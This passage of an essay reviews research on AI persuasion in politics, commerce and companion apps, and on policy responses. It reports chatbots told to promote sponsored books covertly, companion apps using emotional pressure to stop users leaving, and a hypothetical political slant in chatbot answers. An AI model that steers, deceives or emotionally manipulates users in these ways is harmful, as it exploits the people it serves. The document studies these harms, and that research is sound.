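Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations where time was less of an issue. In three experiments, people discussed British policies with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

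| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers looked for naturally talented persuaders through a tournament that started with 1,154 people, but found no convincing evidence that any individual was more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, while the groups of human persuaders converted between 24% and 34%.

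Coaching made the debaters only slightly more persuasive, and the improvement could have been due to chance. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practiced against the AI, reread their old conversations and saw what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterward.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, and not to require special insight into people's weaknesses. A campaign would have no reason to limit its AI this way. But its human staff could paste in prepared answers, which the experiment didn't allow, so AI's lead over a well-organized campaign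 office might be smaller.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A chat in January would probably do little to help a candidate in November. Repeated chats might sustain the effect, but researchers have not tested this over a whole campaign.

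### From opinions to actions

A campaign needs people to vote, give money or volunteer, and a change of opinion may not lead to any of these. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and 18 professional canvassers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much. However, people had only just received the bonus, and about four and a half months later neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

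The most informative study of political action is *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, 14,779 British adults chatted with an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects like nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or about something unrelated to politics. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

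Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, how much the AI changed people's opinions was unrelated to how much it got them to act. In the second experiment, instructing the AI to provide facts was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight instructions for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Having the AI help people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting it combine all the methods raised it by 23.7.

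Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by arguing with its opponents, and studies that measure only opinions wouldn't detect this. But signing a petition is much easier than going to a polling station, and people in these experiments were already at a computer with a form in front of them.

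### Getting voters to talk to a chatbot

Nearly all of these results come from paid participants. A campaign would first have to get voters into a conversation, which Rand calls a high bar. Unusually, the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues measured how hard this is.

The researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on the ads and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. That is $3.63 per conversation, while running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation, so about 99% of the money went to advertising.

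A second campaign offered $1 for a chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 73 wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Recruiting through Prolific, a paid-survey website, was cheaper, but its roughly 110,000 active American users would yield only about 5,500 votes.

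From these tests, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could win over a voter for about half to three quarters of the $100 it costs with ads. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75. The comparison depends heavily on two assumptions about how well experimental results carry over to real life, though people often repeat it as if it showed that AI is cheaper.

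For ads, Chen and colleagues started with the 5-point effect that remained about a month after people had watched a video. They then assumed that a real ad would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points. At 5 cents per viewing, persuading one voter costs $0.05 divided by 0.0005, which is $100. The 1% was the lowest figure that any of 12 experts had given them, and the median expert said 14%. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole 5-point effect would carry over. Changing these assumptions reverses the result:

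| Share of the experimental effect that carries over | Cost per voter with ads | Cost per voter with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Ads 1%, chatbots 100% (the published estimate) | $100 | $48–$75 |
| Ads 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–$75 |
| Ads 14%, chatbots 14% | $7 | $340–$540 |

Even if chatbots keep all of their experimental effect, they are cheaper than ads only if ads keep less than about 2% of theirs. It seems odd to assume that ads lose so much of their effect and chatbots lose none, though the low figure for ads could be right, since Kalla and Broockman found that real campaigns hardly persuade anyone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and they noticed that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. AI has become more persuasive since they did the study. If its effect has doubled, the cost per voter in the first two rows would fall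 to between $24 and $38, which is still well above $7.

The comparison may matter less if campaigns can reach voters without buying ads. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to text back and forth with voters. A text costs little, and replying takes less effort than opening a chatbot. But we don't know how many people would keep replying long enough to change their minds, and the 14-minute conversations in the experiments would be hard to reproduce by text.

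So far, it seems that AI can change many people's opinions if they talk to it, but that campaigns can't easily get people to have those conversations. None of these studies measured the effect of chatbots on an actual election result.

### Who gains from persuasive AI

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading people well doesn't require the largest and most expensive models, which gives a few rich companies and governments less of an advantage than they would otherwise have. The researchers used their reward model to improve Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, and its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A charity, a foreign government or a fraudster could use such a model, and no AI company could refuse them.

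However, the small model relied on a reward model to choose its replies, and that reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with people. At the $2.39 that Chen and colleagues paid for a conversation on Prolific, collecting that many would cost about $135,000. A national party could easily afford this, but a tenants' association couldn't, unless somebody published the result for others to use. The best models have also improved since then, so a small model that matches last year's best is still behind this year's, though perhaps not by enough to matter if voters see only one side's messages.

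Persuasive AI could help poorer groups in other ways. A small charity that can't pay canvassers could run a chatbot that raises more per conversation than canvassers would. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) make this point, and add that people might end up better informed if the AI is more accurate than the political messages it replaces. That standard isn't very demanding, since much political advertising is selective or misleading.

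Equal access to AI wouldn't cancel out the advantage of wealth, and could increase it, because richer parties can pay for more conversations with voters. Suppose two parties have equally good chatbots that each win over 4% of the people they talk to. If one party can afford 500,000 conversations and the other 200,000, the richer party wins over 20,000 voters and the poorer one 8,000, a gap of 12,000. If better AI raises both rates to 8%, the gap doubles to 24,000.

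Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that political campaigns can improve their ads by testing them in experiments, because it is hard to predict which ones will persuade people. Most of the benefit goes to campaigns rich enough to widely show the ads that test best. A rich campaign could likewise test thousands of versions of a chatbot and pay to put the most persuasive one in front of voters.

People already come to popular chatbots, sometimes to talk about politics, which gives the companies that run them an advantage no campaign could buy at a reasonable price. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which such conversations shifted people's political views even though nobody had told the AI to persuade anyone. A company could also make its model refuse to argue for one side, or argue less well for it, although models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI never refused to argue for the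 position they were given in experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le.

If 20 million voters asked a chatbot about an election and a slight slant in its answers changed the votes of three in every thousand, 60,000 votes would change. Chen and colleagues expected about the same number from showing their ad to half of all American adults, but the chatbot's company would spend nothing on advertising. The slant would also be manipulation in the full sense, because users would think they were getting neutral information. The studies described here don't show that any company has done this on purpose, and a company that tried would risk its reputation and its customers. Outsiders could look for a slant by asking a chatbot the same political questions thousands of times, but a slant that appeared only in long private conversations with particular voters would be harder to find.

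## How companies can use AI to steer and charge customers

Many shoppers start conversations with chatbots themselves, whereas political campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30–45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% bought something with AI's help in December 2025. A company that knows a lot about these shoppers can charge each of them more or steer them toward whatever earns it the most. Acemoglu models both practices in *Harms of AI*.

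### A firm that knows each customer's taste

The pricing model has two firms, which could be coffee roasters. One sells the lightest possible roast, numbered 0, and the other sells the darkest, numbered 1. The favorite roasts of their 100 customers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A customer values a bag of her favorite roast at α, and a bag of any other roast at α minus β times the square of its distance from her favorite. If α is 10 and β is 4, a customer whose favorite is exactly in the middle values either firm's coffee at 10 − 4 × 0.5² = 9. For simplicity, coffee costs nothing to make.

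Competition holds the price at 4. A roaster that raised its price by 0.08 would collect roughly 4 more from its 50 customers, but it would lose one of them, who was paying 4, to the other roaster. The average customer loses 0.33 because the coffee doesn't quite suit her. Her surplus, what the coffee is worth to her minus what she pays, is therefore 10 − 0.33 − 4 = 5.67.

One roaster then buys an AI system that works out exactly what each of its customers likes. The roaster blends a coffee for each of them and charges the full 10. The second roaster can't win these customers, because its rival can see what each one would accept and cut the price for that customer alone. So the second roaster changes its roast to suit the middle of its half of the market and charges 9.75, the most its least satisfied customer will pay.

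| Average per customer in the market | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the roaster with AI | 2 | 5 |
| Profit of the other roaster | 2 | 4.88 |
| Customers' surplus | 5.67 | 0.08 |
| Total | 9.67 | 9.96 |

The total rises because the product improves. But the firms' combined profit goes from 4 to 9.88, and customers lose almost everything they used to gain. The second roaster has no AI, yet its profit more than doubles, only because its rival has stopped competing on price. Acemoglu concludes that better data in one firm's hands can raise prices across the market.

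The result depends heavily on only one firm having the data. If both roasters knew every customer's taste, they would offer each customer the same ideal coffee and undercut each other until the price reached their costs. Customers would then keep the whole 10. A third roaster could also enter and sell ordinary coffee for 5. The model therefore describes a market with one dominant data holder and few newcomers better than it describes AI in general.

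Acemoglu separately argues that firms can collect such data cheaply because one person's data can reveal another's tastes. Suppose a platform values each person's data at 1. Ann would pay 0.5 to keep hers private and her sister Bea would pay 3, so Bea ought to keep hers. But the sisters have nearly identical tastes, so once Ann shares her data, the platform can predict what Bea likes. Bea then has no privacy left to protect and will sell her data for almost nothing. Since Bea's data would also reveal Ann's tastes, the platform needn't pay Ann much either. Each sister has made a reasonable decision, but together they lose privacy worth 3.5 while the platform gains at most 2.

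### Evidence on personalized prices

The best-known field evidence shows less harm than the model predicts. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a randomized pricing experiment at a company to train a machine-learning system that set a price for each customer. Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Customers as a group were worse off, but more than 60% of them paid less than they would have under the single price.

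Those two results are compatible. If six customers pay $2 less and four pay $6 more, most of the customers gain, but the ten together pay $12 more. Whether that is unfair depends on who the four are. They may be rich people who can easily afford it, or people who urgently need the product and can't buy it elsewhere.

A profit gain of 19% is also far below the gain in the model, where profits more than double. The company could predict only roughly what each customer would pay. Better AI should narrow that gap, particularly if customers describe their needs to a chatbot. For example, a man who tells a seller's chatbot that his boiler broke this morning and he has a newborn reveals a lot about what he would pay.

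Little public evidence shows how often firms use personal data to set individual prices. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, reported that pricing tools could draw on details such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. It did not estimate how much more anyone paid. Prices can also vary with the time of day or low stock, so a difference in what two shoppers pay doesn't prove that the seller set a price for each of them.

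Shoppers can use AI too. An agent that compares prices at ten shops in a few seconds makes it harder for any one shop to charge a regular customer more than its competitors would, as long as the agent works for the shopper.

### A poor product that pleases at first

Customers in the pricing model at least get something they like, but those in Acemoglu's second model may not. For example, a woman buys face cream from an online platform this month and again next month. A good cream is worth H = 100 a month to her, and a poor one is worth nothing. She thinks cream 1 has a 52% chance of being good (q₁ = 0.52) and cream 2 has a 50% chance (q₂ = 0.50). A good cream always pleases her in the first month, but a poor one also pleases her half the time (λ = 0.5), perhaps because it smells nice.

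The platform charges whatever she expects the cream to be worth, which is 52 for cream 1 and 50 for cream 2. If a cream pleases her, she raises her estimate. Cream 2 would please her in 75 of 100 such cases and would be good in 50 of those 75, so once it has pleased her, she thinks it has a two-thirds chance of being good and will pay 66.7 for the next jar. By the same reasoning, she will pay 68.4 for a second jar of cream 1. If a cream disappoints her, she tries the other.

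A platform that knows no more than the customer does should recommend cream 1, which is also in her interest. Cream 1 earns the platform 116 on average over the two months, compared with 113 for cream 2.

Now suppose the platform has learned from other customers' data that cream 2 is poor but will please her at first, and that cream 1, if it is poor, will disappoint her immediately. The sums change:

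- **Cream 2 first:** 50 + 66.7 = 116.7.
- **Cream 1 first:** 52 + (0.52 × 68.4) + (0.48 × 50) = 111.6.

The platform now earns about 5 more by pushing the cream it knows to be poor, while the woman pays 116.7 for two jars that are worth nothing to her. If she had started with cream 1, she would have received an average of 104 in value for her 111.6. This illustrates Acemoglu's point that manipulation does more than move money from customers to the platform. It also changes what people buy, which in this example destroys 104 of value.

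The model assumes that customers do not realize what the platform knows. The woman treats her pleasant first month as evidence that the cream is good, although the platform picked it because it would please her. If she understood this, she would distrust the recommendation and pay much less. Many people are already a little suspicious of anything marked "recommended for you", so the real effect is probably smaller. But they can't easily tell how suspicious to be, because a platform can also use the same data to find products they will love.

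Using a later version of the model, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) show in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* that AI benefits consumers if a product's false appeal, which they call "glossiness", fades quickly and harms them if it lasts. A restaurant with beautiful photographs and bad food gets one visit from each customer, so a platform that wants repeat business has reason to recommend a better one, but a vitamin pill that does nothing may keep its buyers for years. They also find that a platform with more products can manipulate people more, because it has a larger choice of glossy, low-quality ones to show them.

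All of this is theory, but Acemoglu gives a real example. The American retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant and sent them ads for baby products without making the reason obvious. This shows that a firm can infer something private and act on it, but not that the customers bought anything bad.

### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a chatbot can steer shoppers. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a title from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random, called them "sponsored" and promoted them in five ways. Some participants used a search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

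| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

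Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had no clear effect. People who used the neutral chatbot picked sponsored books only slightly more often than those who used the search page, and the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the instruction to persuade rather than from the conversation itself. The five models were about equally persuasive.

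Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that the chatbot had in fact promoted. Most participants noticed no bias and so scored zero. Even with the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias, though those who did could usually tell which books it had promoted.

The chatbots persuaded people partly by praising the sponsored books, and they wrote about 67 more words on each of those than on the others. But two less obvious tactics were more closely related to success. The chatbots added warnings and reservations about the other books, or described them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. They rarely made things up, so a shopper who checked every statement might find nothing false and still be misled, just as accurate political claims can mislead by leaving out the other side. Because the chatbots chose their own tactics to suit each conversation,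 the experiment can't establish which tactics caused the effect.

The labels had surprisingly little effect. Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored", but more than half of the participants still chose one. The estimate is imprecise, so the labels could have lowered that rate by about 12 points or not at all. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't use it to judge the chatbot's advice. That seems plausible, since the label gives no information about the lukewarm description of the book next to it.

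The chatbot that hid its intent had to be subtler to avoid notice, and it won over far fewer people than the one that persuaded openly. It still succeeded at twice the rate expected by chance, so a company worried about its reputation might accept the weaker effect to keep its intent hidden.

The experiment shows that buyers were steered, but not that they were worse off for it. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random from a catalog based on readers' lists of the decade's best books, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. Participants could also trade their book for $1, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After participants learned which books the researchers had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive conditions. Some people clearly resented the promotion,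 but most still kept their book.

However, the cash offer is a weak test of satisfaction. Only about a third of participants preferred their book to a dollar, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. Most apparently didn't care much which book they got, and people are easier to steer when they don't care. The effect might be smaller for a car or a mortgage, where a mistake is expensive and buyers check more than one source.

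Real sponsors also aren't chosen at random. Steering might do shoppers some good if the firms that pay most for promotion have good products and loyal customers, but it would do harm if those firms have the highest markups or sell products like the second face cream. To find out, researchers would have to see which firms paid and then follow the buyers for months after their purchases.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

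OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free and low-cost plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets rules that separate ads from the chatbot's advice more than any chatbot in the book experiment did. Each ad is labeled and appears apart from the answer, and the company says ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells people. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. Ads are not supposed to appear near conversations about health or politics, and OpenAI does not show them to users it believes are under 18. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

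OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. By August 31, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. There had been 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. But $1 billion a year is less than a dollar per weekly user. At that rate, ads would cover only about 2% of OpenAI's reported third-quarter operating loss, so the company has a strong reason to earn more from them.

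EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects and presents ads without using the model that writes its answers. Software first turns the conversation into search queries to find ads that might match. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model then reads the chat and picks candidates based on what the user seems to want over several turns. Further checks remove ads that are irrelevant or break the rules, and an auction determines the winning ad and its price. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

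If the system works as described, a shoe company can't pay to have ChatGPT praise its shoes, which protects users from what the persuasive chatbots did in the book experiment. But OpenAI still decides which ad people see as they make a decision, partly based on their past chats. In this respect, its business resembles the one Zuboff described, in which a company sells the use of its predictions about people and keeps the data. Unlike the firms in her account, OpenAI tells users what it is doing and lets them turn off the personalization.

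The main evidence that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is OpenAI's own assurance. In March the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this is weak support. The book experiment found that people rarely notice when a chatbot steers them, so they might keep trusting ChatGPT even if ads changed its answers. An outside researcher could run a better test by asking the same few thousand shopping questions on free accounts and on the more expensive plans, which have no ads, to see whether advertisers' products came up more often on the free accounts. The researcher would have to allow for the fact that different plans may use different models.

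Commercial pressure to weaken the separation between ads and answers could grow. A marketing executive told the trade publication AdExchanger that a paid placement may not appeal to users once the chatbot has told them the best options and prices. An honest answer can therefore lower the value of the ad beneath it. He suggested that advertisers could offer a discount, which is harmless, but a less scrupulous company might make the answer vaguer. Salvi and colleagues note that AI companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", so current promises may not hold in five years.

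OpenAI is already testing something closer to the persuasive chatbot. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced "Sponsored Agents", which let people click an ad to chat with a business's sponsored agent. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that the test involved some American advertisers, and that OpenAI labels these conversations as ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

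A person who opens such a chat knows which company sponsors it, much as a customer in a Toyota showroom knows who employs the salesman. Participants in the book experiment had a harder task, because one chatbot gave them general advice and promoted particular books at the same time. The 55.5% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for Sponsored Agents. It is still a reason to doubt that the label alone will protect people, since the agent will look and write much like the assistant they were using just before.

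### Search ads and social media feeds

Earlier online advertising took two main forms, which give companies different incentives. A search engine shows ads to people who are already looking for something, such as running shoes, and earns money when they click an ad and leave. A social media feed sells advertisers its users' attention, so it earns more the longer they stay.

The book experiment could not test what makes search ads valuable, so its results don't show that these ads hardly work. The researchers promoted books at random, while a real shoe company pays to appear when people search for shoes. Search ads are also easy to ignore, because a shopper can scroll past them to the other results. If a chatbot describes four books coolly and one warmly, she has no other results to turn to.

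Acemoglu argues that a social media platform trying to maximize engagement has no incentive to interrupt the spread of unreliable posts, because people who stop to check a story spend less time sharing it. The platform therefore benefits from grouping users with others who already agree with them. His model describes this incentive, but the size of the effect has to be measured empirically.

Chatbot advertising so far looks more like search advertising than feed advertising. OpenAI reports that most of its campaigns bid for clicks or for results such as sales, which rewards showing a relevant ad at the right time. But longer conversations give the company more places to put ads and tell it more about the user, so it also has some of the same incentives as a company that runs a feed. Its newest format is closer to feed advertising because it sells a few seconds of users' attention while they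 wait for something else. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, and *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes them as filling the processing time between prompts.

### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

The incentive to prolong conversations is strongest in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and earn money from subscriptions, extra features and ads. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

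Five of the apps used emotional pressure in 37.4% of their replies. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika and Character.ai in between. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at a secret, acting hurt, or describing a physical attempt to hold the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellness and operates as a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics. A companion app can evidently work without them, although Flourish, unlike the others, doesn't depend on ads or paid extras.

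De Freitas and colleagues regard the pattern as exploitation by the companies, but the audit doesn't quite establish that. Several of the apps host characters that users created, and a language model trained on many romance novels may produce a clingy lover without anyone at the company asking for one. The companies could surely stop it, though, and those that measure success by time spent in the app have little reason to.

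The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply | Further messages (average) | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 3.6 | 98 |
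| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.6 | 63 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| The user is leaving too early | 1.0 | 43 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.9 | 42 |

Every kind of pressure kept people chatting longer, and hinting at something unsaid worked best by far. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. About three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go, and more than 40% were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot what time they could talk again that evening.

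This tactic is closer to manipulation than most advertising is. It relies on the courtesy of not walking out on someone mid-sentence, which people extend to software that has no feelings to hurt. But it kept people for only a short time, at most about 80 extra seconds on average. The researchers also paid the participants, who had not talked to the companion before. A lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

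The tactics also don't apply to most conversations, because users usually leave without saying goodbye. In data from three chatbots, including Flourish, users said goodbye in only 12–23% of conversations. If users of the five apps that applied pressure say goodbye about as often, and 37.4% of the replies to those goodbyes apply emotional pressure, 4–9% of all their conversations would end with it. But people who chatted for longer were more likely to say goodbye, so the heaviest users would face this pressure most often.

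Unlike the book buyers, these users can see the pressure, which gives them some protection. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it, especially if the companion sounded needy or controlling. The hint at something unsaid drew much less open annoyance in the earlier experiment, so a company that wanted to keep both its users and its reputation would presumably choose that one. The company might not notice if the other farewells drove users away, because longer sessions appear in its data the same day, while a user who quits months after a conversation because of it looks like any other lost customer.

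## Whether law, bargaining and design can prevent these harms

Some of the harms come from choices about how to use AI. In the book experiment, the chatbot that described books neutrally and the one that pushed sponsored titles ran on the same models with different instructions. The guided tutor and the plain chatbot in the Turkish schools also differed only in their instructions. In both cases a less harmful version already exists, so a remedy has to get whoever controls the AI to choose it.

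Wages and skills depend less on who is in control. Suppose ten translators jointly own their agency, and AI begins to produce acceptable translations for a tenth of their price. If they kept charging the old price, their clients would leave. If they adopt the AI, they share any savings among themselves rather than with shareholders, but they still translate less and get out of practice. Changing who owns AI can therefore change who gets the money but may not do much to preserve skills.

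### Taxing labor and machines more equally

The US taxes labor much more heavily than equipment, which can make it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that costs more before tax. The gap has grown, and the Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* summarizes estimates by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo that the effective tax on equipment, software and buildings fell from 15% in the 1990s to about 5% in the past 20 years.

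Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* describes reducing "bonus depreciation" as a possible fix. This rule lets a business deduct most of a machine's price from its taxable income immediately, instead of over the machine's useful life. Suppose a firm pays 21% tax and buys a machine for $100,000. Deducting the whole price now saves it $21,000. Deducting the price in five equal yearly parts, starting now, saves the same total, but at 8% interest those savings are worth only about $18,100 today. The immediate deduction is therefore worth about $2,900 more to the firm. Congress moved away from this remedy in 2025 by making a full immediate deduction permanent.

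Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms, which would include a tax on automation itself, would raise employment by 1.14–1.96%. The US labor share has fallen by more than six percentage points since the start of the century, so even the full reform would reverse only about an eighth of the decline.

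Those figures come from a model, and the most relevant measured evidence suggests the opposite. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) compared American factories that benefited more from bonus depreciation with those that benefited less. The factories that benefited more bought more equipment and employed more people, though wages and productivity didn't rise. Lower costs apparently led them to expand. AI might have a different effect, because a new press needs someone to run it and an AI agent may not.

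Other critics think such taxes would hurt the workers they are meant to help. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020) argued that taxing machinery more heavily would slow wage growth significantly. This is plausible for machines that raise productivity a lot, but less so for the "so-so automation" that worries Acemoglu. The Tax Foundation adds that cashiers replaced by self-checkout machines can do other useful work.

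Restrepo himself raises an objection to taxing AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) points out that an AI company with few rivals already charges more than its costs. Suppose an hour of AI work costs $10 to supply, and every 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 2%. The most profitable price is then $20, so customers who would pay $15 go without. The high price already protects some workers from replacement, but it harms customers. A $2 tax on each hour would raise the price to $24, which would harm customers further and protect workers only a little more.

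Lehr and Restrepo examined 525 occupations, assuming that AI could do the work for half the cost. They found that in every occupation, the gains from wider use of AI outweighed their concerns about who would lose income, though they said higher prices might be justified in the very short run, while workers adjust. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the argument holds only if AI companies have considerable market power, which those companies might prefer to deny.

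This argument against taxing AI also doesn't apply to cutting taxes on wages, which would make people cheaper to hire without making AI more expensive. That tax cut therefore looks like the safer half of the reform, although the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

### The Hollywood writers' contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a union for film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Michigan Public (2023) reported that members then approved a contract with 99% of the vote. The contract bars studios from treating AI as a writer or AI-generated text as source material. Studios usually pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without this rule a studio could have generated a rough draft with a chatbot and paid a writer the lower rate to fix it. Studios must also tell writers when material they provide came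 from AI. They can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees.

This is close to what Belshaw wanted, because the writers have some say in which parts of their work they give up. The contract also prevents a modern version of the practice Braverman described, in which an employer splits a skilled job into parts and pays less for what remains.

The union kept these protections in its next contract, which runs until May 2030, but added little to them. According to the WGA's summary, a studio must now notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers, but the summary includes no right to be paid or to refuse. Health insurance took priority in the negotiations because the union's health fund was running short of money. WGA (2026) reports that 90.38% of votes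 were in favor of the contract.

The contract terms are enforceable, but their effect on jobs and pay is unknown and would be difficult to measure because the whole industry has been shrinking. The contracts also don't require studios to hire a certain total number of writers, so a studio can make fewer shows without breaking any rule about AI.

Few workers can do what the writers did. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. The writers could also stop production because studios still needed them. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios much less. Workers who want such protections therefore have a reason to negotiate early, while their employers still depend on them.

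### Giving the public a share

Public ownership would redistribute AI companies' profits rather than limit them. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would go furthest. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving a public fund half of each company. The president would appoint a seven-member board, subject to Senate approval, to oversee the fund. The board could use the fund's votes to oppose decisions that threatened widespread job losses.

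McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. The government could spend 5% of that each year, or $350 billion, roughly $1,000 per American. Any later gains would also be shared much more equally. If AI companies became $1 trillion more valuable, the fund's half would be worth nearly $1,500 per person. Under current patterns of stock ownership, a household in the poorer half of the country would gain about $150 on average.

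The bill's main weakness is its source of money. The fund couldn't sell its stock, and Roll Call reports that Sanders expected the payments to come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Since the fund would own half the stock, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. At Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, its part of that would be $87.5 billion a year, more than its entire revenue at the third-quarter rate. The fund might therefore hold stock worth trillions for years before it could pay anyone $1,000.

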